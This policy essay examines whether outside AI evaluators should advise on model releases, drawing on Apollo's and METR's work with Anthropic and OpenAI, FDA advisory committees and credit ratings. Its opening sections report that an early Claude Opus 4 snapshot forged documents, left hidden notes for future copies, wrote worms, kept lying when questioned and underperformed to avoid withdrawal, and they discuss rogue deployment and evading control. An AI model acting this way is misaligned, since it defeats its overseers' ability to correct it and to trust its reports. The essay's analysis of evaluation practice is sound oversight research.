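Anthropic contracted with Apollo to test whether an early snapshot of the model, saved partway through development, was willing and able to commit sabotage. Apollo largely reused methods from its earlier research on scheming. In most of the tests, Apollo used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation starts, to tell the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

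Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. When Apollo questioned it, it sometimes continued the deception. It could also deliberately underperform if it found information that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

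Apollo thought the worms, forgeries and notes would probably all have failed in practice. The snapshot was also worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models, and Apollo believed it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of it to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, which the company had not yet fixed. While looking into this, staff found that they had accidentally trained the model without the only dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They doubted that this was the whole cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the training. Anthropic also pointed out that none of Apollo's tests used an ordinary prompt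 asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and that company names like "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios look artificial. It still called the increase in bad behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

Anthropic released the repaired model in May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, among other evidence, and believed that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. Those audits deserve some weight. Anthropic searched 414 of the final model's transcripts for signs that it had noticed the situation was fictional, and found only five possible cases. (A model can of course suspect a test without mentioning it.)

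Anthropic judged its own fix with its own tool. It would have been better evidence if Apollo, an outside evaluator, had rerun its tests on the final model. If the snapshot had schemed in, say, 60 of 100 scenarios and the final model in 10 of the same 100, readers could have seen how much the fix achieved.

### What the advice added to the findings

Apollo found the snapshot very deceptive but not very dangerous. Its evaluators, who had watched the model, advised against both releasing it and using it inside the company. Someone who read only the test results could have decided that the model was fit for release, on the grounds that a model whose schemes always fail does little harm, and might not have thought about internal use.

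The summary Anthropic printed doesn't explain how Apollo got from the findings to the advice. Apollo didn't say what rate of deception it would have accepted, or discuss whether closer supervision would have made the snapshot safe enough for some internal work. A developer preparing its next model therefore can't tell how much that model must improve on this one to be acceptable to Apollo. Conditional advice might have achieved more. If Apollo had advised against deployment until the model did no worse on these tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic would have had to rerun the tests or explain why it hadn't.

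Apollo advised against releasing this snapshot, but customers got a different version, so Anthropic did not override its evaluator by releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic probably never meant to release the snapshot publicly, in which case Apollo was advising against a public launch that nobody had proposed.

The objection that Apollo Research tested only an early snapshot is weaker for internal use, which can begin long before launch. Apollo has warned that a misaligned model inside the company might set up a rogue deployment of itself or try to poison its successor, and an early version is the right one to test for such risks. Anthropic didn't say in its reply to Apollo whether staff were using the snapshot for ordinary work, so outsiders can't tell whether the company followed the advice against internal use.

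Even so, the case is poor evidence about whether recommendations change what developers do. Anthropic already knew about the problem and had commercial reasons to fix it, since few customers want a model that will help any user buy stolen identities. It gave up almost nothing by following the advice. A real test would be a recommendation, a week before launch, against releasing a finished model that the developer thinks is fine.

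Other system cards from 2025 and 2026 may contain release advice that attracted less attention. Apollo has continued to contribute to them. In July 2026 it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and its *Scheming research* page describes comparing the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. Testing several versions can show whether a problem is shrinking or growing as the launch approaches, which partly answers the objection about early snapshots.

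OpenAI seems to want evidence from outsiders more than advice. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: independent tests, reviews of the company's methods, and trials by specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, for example, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a version that didn't refuse harmful requests. They scored how much it would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the scores in its overall assessment for deployment and drew the conclusion itself.

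### METR's change of role

In 2024, METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct people who thought it was auditing AI companies. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. Its staff had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody formally expected the work to inform a deployment decision. The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, couldn't retrain GPT-4 and never saw the version that OpenAI released.

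By October 2025 METR was reviewing a developer's whole argument about risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Opus 4 had been released five months earlier, so the review could not have informed the decision to release it.

A review the following spring showed an advantage of reviewing a model after its release. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could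 speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including results from METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An evaluator who had to recommend for or against release on launch day would have had neither this later evidence nor a convincing case from the developer, and might well have advised delaying a model that METR later judged to be low-risk. That delay could still have been reasonable, but it would have had drawbacks, and METR never had to decide whether the delay was worth them.

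In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of a later report, from August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

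This is a conclusion about risk, not a recommendation about deployment, because METR did not decide how much risk is acceptable or weigh that risk against the models' benefits. A company satisfied with a best guess of "low" could keep its models available, while a regulator who wanted misalignment ruled out could hold back the next model until the evidence improved.

METR's reason, that the models' capabilities were limited, is probably more useful for the next release than its verdict. If safeguards had kept the risk low, they might do the same for a stronger model. But the next model will probably be more capable, so limited capabilities can't be relied on to keep its risk low. If METR had said only that Anthropic could keep its current models in use, readers would not have learned this.

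Apollo had also found a model that it couldn't trust but that was too weak to do catastrophic harm. Apollo recommended against deployment, while METR concluded that the risk was low. The models were very different, and METR was reviewing a written argument, whereas Apollo had watched a model scheme. But the conclusions also differed partly because METR was asking whether a catastrophe was likely, while Apollo was asking whether anybody should use the model. A deceptive model can do plenty of damage short of a catastrophe.

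For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusion.

### Judging how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

In November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, and added that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

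Anthropic had set that threshold itself, so METR could comment on it without choosing one of its own. Conclusions like this may be a useful middle course for evaluators who don't want to make recommendations. If a developer has promised to delay a release or add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, an evaluator only has to say whether the model has crossed it. Because of the promise, that finding has much of the effect of a recommendation. Vague thresholds make this harder, though, and METR's use of "plausible" left Anthropic room to disagree.

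The second document was METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic said it made heavy redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

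Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing instructions for speeding up AI research could make the problem worse. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can contribute most when evidence is ambiguous, but the redactions kept them from seeing this evidence.

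Ajeya Cotra had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She contributed to METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face but was writing in a personal capacity. She argued that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a high-level judgment, she wrote, it is very hard to tell whether they did a good job, and easier for companies to choose friendly evaluators.

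Cotra accepted that some redaction is unavoidable. She thought METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to her ideal, but even that report left out the prompts its investigators had used. The acceleration assessment was much further from her ideal, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's. If METR had also advised on Anthropic's next release, it would have asked readers to trust its judgment of acceptable risk as well as its reading of evidence they couldn't see.

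The assessment gave no such advice, but NPR reported that it had raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people were calling for new regulation. Public concern influences developers less directly than a recommendation they follow, but it reaches politicians, who can make rules for every developer.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

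In one excerpt from its older contracts, which OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers needed the company's written approval to publish anything. OpenAI offered all its outside testers compensation that never depended on the results, and some declined it.

Agreements for embedded evaluators are more generous. Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

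OpenAI made separate agreements with its four evaluators, each with its own subject.

| Evaluator | Subject | What it will publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Risk assessments | Some sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence |
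| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, then probably the monitoring system | Findings | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

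None of these descriptions invites or forbids advice on release. Anthropic comes closest to specifying what evaluators should provide, since it wants them to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks" of building its models. An evaluator could presumably also recommend for or against release, though one that depends on the developer for access might hesitate. Outsiders might not hear about such a recommendation. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

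Much of the work at OpenAI isn't designed to answer questions about release. Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine the company's tests, and could judge their quality without learning whether any particular model is safe. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which is why Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

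Apollo's work is the most likely to lead to advice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. One of the claims the team will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo found that they had, OpenAI would immediately have to decide whether to keep using them, and Apollo would be well placed to advise.

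Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired in October, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators. NPR quoted his public complaint that embedded auditing will fail if auditors are "hired to do a specific job" without the access an employee has. An evaluator who does a narrow assignment well may still miss the best reason to delay a launch.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, and will also publish which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could apply its own risk threshold to the full evidence, which the public can't do.

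Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The November agreements let OpenAI request such delays. Delay makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers, but it works badly for release advice. If an evaluator recommends holding a model back for a month but has to wait two months to say so publicly, the advice will come out after the launch.

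Confidentiality terms may also affect which recommendations the public hears about. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The contract excerpts from 2025 treat the outputs of any unreleased version as confidential, along with work that testers base on them. If an evaluator under such terms advises against release and the developer agrees and shelves the model, the results stay confidential unless the developer allows publication. The evaluator has a better chance of publishing if the developer rejects the advice and launches the model.

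The public would then hear more about advice that developers rejected than about advice they followed, and might hear nothing about internal use. Such a rule would have covered Apollo's tests of the Opus 4 snapshot, because that version never went on sale. Outsiders know about Apollo's recommendation because Anthropic chose to publish it, so the shortage of similar cases in public documents is weak evidence that evaluators don't give such advice in private.

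## What do drug advisory committees show about recommending without deciding?

Evaluators have rarely advised publicly against an AI release, so there is too little evidence to tell how often developers follow such advice. Drug regulation has a much longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and in difficult cases it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public. The FDA doesn't have to follow these votes, and researchers have compared hundreds of them with what the agency did next.

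### From trial data to a public vote

A contested drug usually goes through six steps:

1. The company tests the drug on patients, normally in controlled trials, and submits the data to the FDA.
2. The FDA's own scientists review the data and often run their own analyses.
3. If the agency wants outside advice, it calls a meeting, picks the panel and writes the questions.
4. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's scientists present their views. Panel members question them, and the public can usually comment.
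5. The members all vote at the same time, then explain their votes.
6. The FDA decides whether to approve the drug. It doesn't have to follow the vote.

The agency can also skip the committee, and usually does. Committees reviewed 59 percent of the drugs approved in 2011 but only 6 percent of those approved in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*).

The wording of the question determines what kind of advice the committee gives. A committee asked "Should the FDA approve this drug?" gives the equivalent of a deployment recommendation, while one asked "Do these trials provide strong evidence that it works?" gives only a conclusion about the evidence. Suppose all 13 members believe that a drug shrinks tumours, but 7 think the trial was too weak to justify approval. They would vote 13 to 0 that the drug shrinks tumours, and 7 to 6 against approving it. Daval,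 Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the wording varied substantially even between meetings that faced the same regulatory choice. They thought this might influence votes but didn't measure the effect.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examines 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted. The FDA went against the committee 22 percent of the time, and it was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) breaks down these disagreements. Of the 62 cases in which the FDA was stricter, 48 involved new products that the committee had favoured, and the FDA later approved 29 of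 them. In 12 of the 21 cases in which the FDA was more lenient, the committee wanted a safety measure, such as a new warning, that the agency had not taken within a year.

"Stricter" may therefore be misleading. In 73 of the 83 disagreements, the committee wanted a change, whether a new drug or a new warning, and the FDA left things as they were. That could reflect caution or slowness.

Daval and colleagues seem at first to contradict this, because they found that the FDA was more likely to approve a drug against advice than to refuse one against advice. They studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and checked the outcome of votes on new drugs twice:

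| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.) After one year, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often. It then kept approving drugs from both groups, sometimes because of new evidence. The median wait for the drugs it approved was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The FDA seldom called the committee back to review the new evidence, so many members who had voted no never got to say whether that evidence changed their minds.

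By the later date, the FDA's decisions matched 88 percent of the votes on new drugs. But committees and the agency both say yes most of the time, so they would have agreed in about 62 percent of cases even if the FDA had ignored the votes.

The 88 percent figure doesn't show how much influence the committees have. Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA may find its advisers persuasive, that the advisers may be good at predicting what the agency would do anyway, or that the agency may set up meetings to get the answer it wants. A developer that always followed its evaluator's recommendations would raise the same doubts.

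### Money and voting order

Members with financial ties to a company seem to favour it, though this depends on the kind of tie. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Members who had served on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had 4.97 times the odds. If 60 percent of members without ties supported a drug, these ratios would imply support from about 69 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second.

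Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias, which is mildly encouraging for AI evaluators that work with several developers, such as METR and Apollo. But the study can't establish that the money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire experts who already like their approach. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund.

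Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud in turn. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, by Urfalino and Costa, describes a reform that kept the vote public but made it simultaneous. Newham and Midjord used the change to estimate how much members had been copying one another. In their model, about half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and members did so in about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn. Simultaneous voting made better use of what the members knew. Emory University's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* reports that Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, who studied 17 years of data from more than 500 meetings, also favour it.

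Members still hear one another speak before they vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of one medical device panel from 1997 to 2005, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. The reason isn't obvious, because members who simply copied earlier speakers would end up in the minority less often. Evaluators testing the same AI model could reduce their influence on one another by writing down their conclusions before reading anyone else's.

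### Aducanumab

Biogen developed aducanumab to treat Alzheimer's disease by removing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials of the same design because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed that the high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 percent, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, but the other showed no benefit. The FDA's clinical reviewers were impressed by the better trial, but an FDA statistician thought the evidence too weak.

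The committee met on 6 November 2020, with a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had written together. It voted on four questions:

| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the better trial, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small early trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
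| Considering everything, is it reasonable to use the better trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

None of the questions asked whether the FDA should approve the drug. Newspapers and researchers have still treated the result as a vote against approval, which is reasonable because the FDA requires evidence that a drug works before approving it. When everyone knows the standard for approval, a panel that votes only on the evidence is in effect making a recommendation.

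On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab anyway. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug that improves a biological marker if the improvement is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial. The marker was amyloid, although a senior FDA official had told the committee in November that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence that the drug worked. The committee therefore never voted on the FDA's eventual basis for approval, although its third question came closest and no member voted no on it.

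Three committee members resigned over the approval, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. Another, David Knopman, had not voted because he had worked on one of the trials.

The FDA's acting commissioner asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. In December 2022 two committees of the House of Representatives reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities" and criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen, including the joint briefing document. In January 2025 the inspector general reported on 24 drugs given accelerated approval and raised concerns about how the FDA had handled 3 of them, including aducanumab.

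By then the drug had failed commercially. Biogen had halved its initial price of about $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The public vote exposed the disagreement before the approval, so the FDA couldn't present its decision as the experts' consensus. Anyone could also see from the transcript that the agency had changed its argument. But the vote didn't prevent the approval, and the FDA didn't call the committee back to consider the new argument. The meeting also didn't reveal how closely the agency had worked with the company. Congressional investigators, who could demand documents, uncovered most of that.

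It is hard to tell whether the vote contributed to the drug's failure, since doctors and insurers could also read the trial results. The evidence for removing amyloid has since turned out stronger than many critics expected. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. That is a reason not to treat the committee's vote as settling the science, though it doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

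### The European procedure

In the European Union, one body also recommends and another decides, but the recommendation carries more weight. A committee of the European Medicines Agency, made up mainly of experts nominated by national governments, assesses the company's evidence and recommends for or against authorisation. The European Commission then makes the binding decision. It nearly always follows the recommendation and has to explain any departure from it.

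The committee recommended against aducanumab in December 2021, and Biogen withdrew its European application the following April. The committee also recommended against lecanemab at first, but it re-examined the case and in November 2024 recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients. In January 2025 the Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information. The committee did not change its recommendation, and the Commission authorised the drug in April.

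The Commission has no large scientific staff to redo the assessment, so it has little basis for overruling the committee on the science. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has formal authority while the committee has most of the real authority. The FDA can disagree with its advisers confidently because it has its own scientists, who may know the application better than advisers who meet for a day.

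Likewise, a developer, with its large technical staff, might treat a recommendation on deploying an AI model as one opinion among many, while a minister with no testing staff might treat it as practically a decision.

### Attempts to drop the vote

Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, thought most advisory committee meetings didn't need a vote (Eglovitch 2024, *Califf says major effort underway to reform advisory committee meetings*). Other senior officials wanted to keep the votes (RAPS, *FDA working to streamline adcomm system, hybrid model here to stay*). Califf also wanted committees to spend more time on questions that affect many products and less on individual drugs (Pink Sheet, *US FDA Advisory Committees’ Future*).

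Califf had a point, because a vote of 7 to 6 looks the same whether the members were certain or torn. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* reports a search of transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for cancer experts who said they had struggled with a yes-or-no choice. Members' explanations after voting preserve some of what the count leaves out. But without any vote, the agency could more freely describe the discussion as it liked. It would find it hard to call 10 votes against and none in favour a mixed response, but easy to pick a few encouraging remarks out of a long transcript.

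In September 2025, the FDA's head of drug review, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to get away from meetings on individual drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he said they were a great deal of work and redundant now that the agency was publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the agency uses a letter to explain a decision it has already made, whereas it holds a meeting to get advice beforehand. The letters also cover only rejections, while the fiercest disputes tend to be about approvals, such as aducanumab's.

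Tidmarsh seemed to soften his position before he resigned in November, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). The article cites an analysts' count of seven meetings in 2025, in which the FDA went against its advisers three times. The rate had been 16 percent from 2020 to 2024, but with only seven votes, the agency would go against three or more about 9 percent of the time by chance at that rate. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports 14 meetings for the year, down from 38 in 2024.

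FDA advisory committee meetings resumed in spring 2026 after a nine-month gap (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*). In June, a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had refused to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

Replimune's melanoma treatment provides the best recent evidence that a panel's vote can matter. The FDA had rejected the treatment twice, and agency scientists told the panel that Replimune hadn't clearly shown it worked. On 30 July the panel voted 10 to 3 that the results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful" (Gardner (2026), in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). The FDA approved the treatment a week later. The main trial had no comparison group, about a quarter of patients responded, and continued approval depends on a larger trial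 due to report in late 2027 (Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*).

The panel may not deserve all the credit, because the FDA's leadership had also changed. Commissioner Marty Makary left in May (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*), and his successors may have called the meeting because they were already reconsidering.

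A vote the week before showed how much a panel's recommendation depends on who sits on it. Narrow majorities recommended letting pharmacies make medicines from four peptides (small protein-like molecules), which the FDA had banned from such use over safety concerns. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that nobody had rigorously tested them for the proposed uses. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favoured them. In June, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) had reported that some of the panel's experts promoted peptides. FDA staff also raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting (RAPS's *This Week at FDA*).

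At the end of September, the FDA began a national search for new committee members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its process (FDA, 2026). Tidmarsh's position a year earlier was very different. But the agency's leaders can largely decide how often to consult a panel, and on 1 December *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another change in leadership.

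### How far the comparison with AI goes

An FDA committee considers a drug for a particular use. Replimune's treatment, for example, is for people whose melanoma has got worse after certain other drugs, and patients take it alongside one of those drugs. A frontier model isn't limited in this way. The same release might help a hospital write notes, a student learn French and a criminal write malicious code, so a single vote for or against it has to combine benefits and harms to unrelated people. Patients also usually accept a drug's risks for their own benefit, while the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model.

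Drug advisers also have a legal standard to apply. US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, normally from well-controlled trials, and the agency weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. Experts can disagree about whether a trial meets that standard, as they did over aducanumab, but they are all applying the same one. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for release. Eleven experts could accept the same estimate of a model's risk and still vote 6 to 5 for release because their risk thresholds differ. Replacing one member could reverse the result even if the evidence stayed the same.

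The evidence about AI models is also weaker than the evidence about drugs. In a controlled drug trial, researchers compare patients who get the drug with patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment. Model tests mostly measure what a system can do in artificial conditions, and evaluators have to infer how much harm it would cause in real use. A model, unlike a tumour, might also notice that it is being tested and behave better. Drug regulators sometimes act on weaker evidence, including trials without a comparison group, but they can require a confirmatory trial afterwards. An AI developer could monitor its model after release, but usually couldn't compare the results with what would have happened if it had held the model back.

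A committee also takes time to organise. The FDA normally allows six to ten months to review a new drug, and the drug stays the same throughout. AI evaluators often have only weeks or days, and the model may change in the meantime, as Claude Opus 4 did after Apollo's tests. Some evidence about models also could not safely be discussed at a public meeting, because it would be too useful to attackers.

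The biggest difference between drug advisory committees and AI evaluators is who makes the final decision. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so the committee advises a public agency that can refuse. Some people want governments to regulate AI in the same way, but at present an evaluator like Apollo usually advises the company that wants to sell the model. The FDA's record of following its advisers is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would follow an evaluator's advice to hold back a profitable release.

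Some of the committees' methods don't depend on any of this. A panel that had taken no part in the tests could answer a narrow question about an AI model, such as whether the evidence supports the developer's claim that its safeguards would stop a novice from making a biological weapon. Members could vote at the same time, publish their reasons, and meet again if the developer changed its argument. They would not have to choose a risk threshold for release. Someone other than the developer would need to choose the panel's members and write its questions.

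## What do credit ratings show about opinions that others treat as decisions?

A drug advisory committee makes a recommendation, and an official decides whether to follow it. Credit rating agencies claim only to publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay, and they tell investors that a rating isn't advice to buy. But under many US regulations and investment rules, investors could hold a bond only if an agency had rated it highly enough, so the agency's opinion often had the effect of a decision. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the business before the financial crisis of 2008. They never advised anyone to buy the mortgage securities that later collapsed, but banks could hardly have sold those securities without the agencies' top rating.

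### How an agency makes a rating

S&P's and Fitch's grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted. Moody's uses slightly different letters. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or "junk". In the terms used for AI evaluation, a rating is a risk conclusion. The agency judges how likely a default is but doesn't advise investors on whether the interest makes the risk worth taking.

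Analysts can rate an ordinary company's bond largely from its published accounts, but a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is harder to rate. The arranging bank pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first. If a $100 million pool has a $70 million AAA tranche, investors in the lower tranches absorb the first $30 million of losses, so the AAA tranche can be much safer than the loans behind it.

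Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how an agency rated such a deal:

1. The bank sent the agency the proposed terms, often with only a projected list of the assets.
2. Analysts estimated how likely each asset was to default, how much money investors would recover, and how far defaults would come together.
3. A computer model simulated the pool's losses and showed how large each tranche could be while still meeting the default standard for its grade.
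4. A committee made the formal assessment, and could depart from the model. The agency and the bank might also argue over the assumptions.
5. After the sale, a surveillance analyst monitored the deal, and the agency changed the rating if necessary.

Banks could use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the model's likely output before they asked for a rating. In 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, examined all three agencies and, according to HousingWire, found that none had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating CDOs and mortgage securities. Without such procedures, a rating committee relies heavily on its own judgment, and outsiders have little way to check how it reached a rating.

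### How an opinion became a condition

Investors used ratings before regulators did. US bank regulators began to rely on them in the 1930s, and in 1975 the SEC started to designate agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. In the resulting system, banks and insurers had to hold different amounts of capital depending on the ratings of their bonds, and many pension and money market funds could buy only investment-grade securities (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

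Suppose an agency lowers a bond from BBB− to BB+, the next grade down. The agency has said only that the risk is a little higher, but funds restricted to investment-grade bonds may now have to sell, and the price may fall sharply. A cut from A to A− might reflect just as large a change in the borrower's finances and force nobody to sell. The agency didn't choose the funds' cutoff, but it knows that its grade for a borderline bond will affect who may own it.

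Banks also made ratings a condition of their own deals. CDO prospectuses typically specified the minimum grades each tranche needed before the sale could go ahead. In 2010 Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's parent company, testified that a rating was only one aid to investors' judgment and "not a buy, sell or hold recommendation" (HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*). This accurately described what Moody's published, but it was little help to a fund manager whose rules depended on the grade.

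The hearing was part of an investigation by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crisis. The commission concluded that investors had relied on the agencies, "often blindly", and in some cases had been required to use ratings. It called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction."

### Issuer-pays and rating shopping

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began instead to charge the issuer, which is the company or bank that sells the bond. Cheap photocopying arrived at about the same time and let investors share ratings without paying. By 2008 S&P was charging corporate issuers up to 0.0425 percent of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee on a $500 million bond could reach $212,500.

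Issuers pay for their ratings, and a high rating makes borrowing cheaper, so they usually want a high rating more than an accurate one. An issuer can get a high rating by shopping around, even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security deserves AA, and each of three agencies has an independent 20 percent chance of mistakenly rating it AAA. An issuer that can see all three ratings and publish only the best one will get AAA 49 percent of the time.

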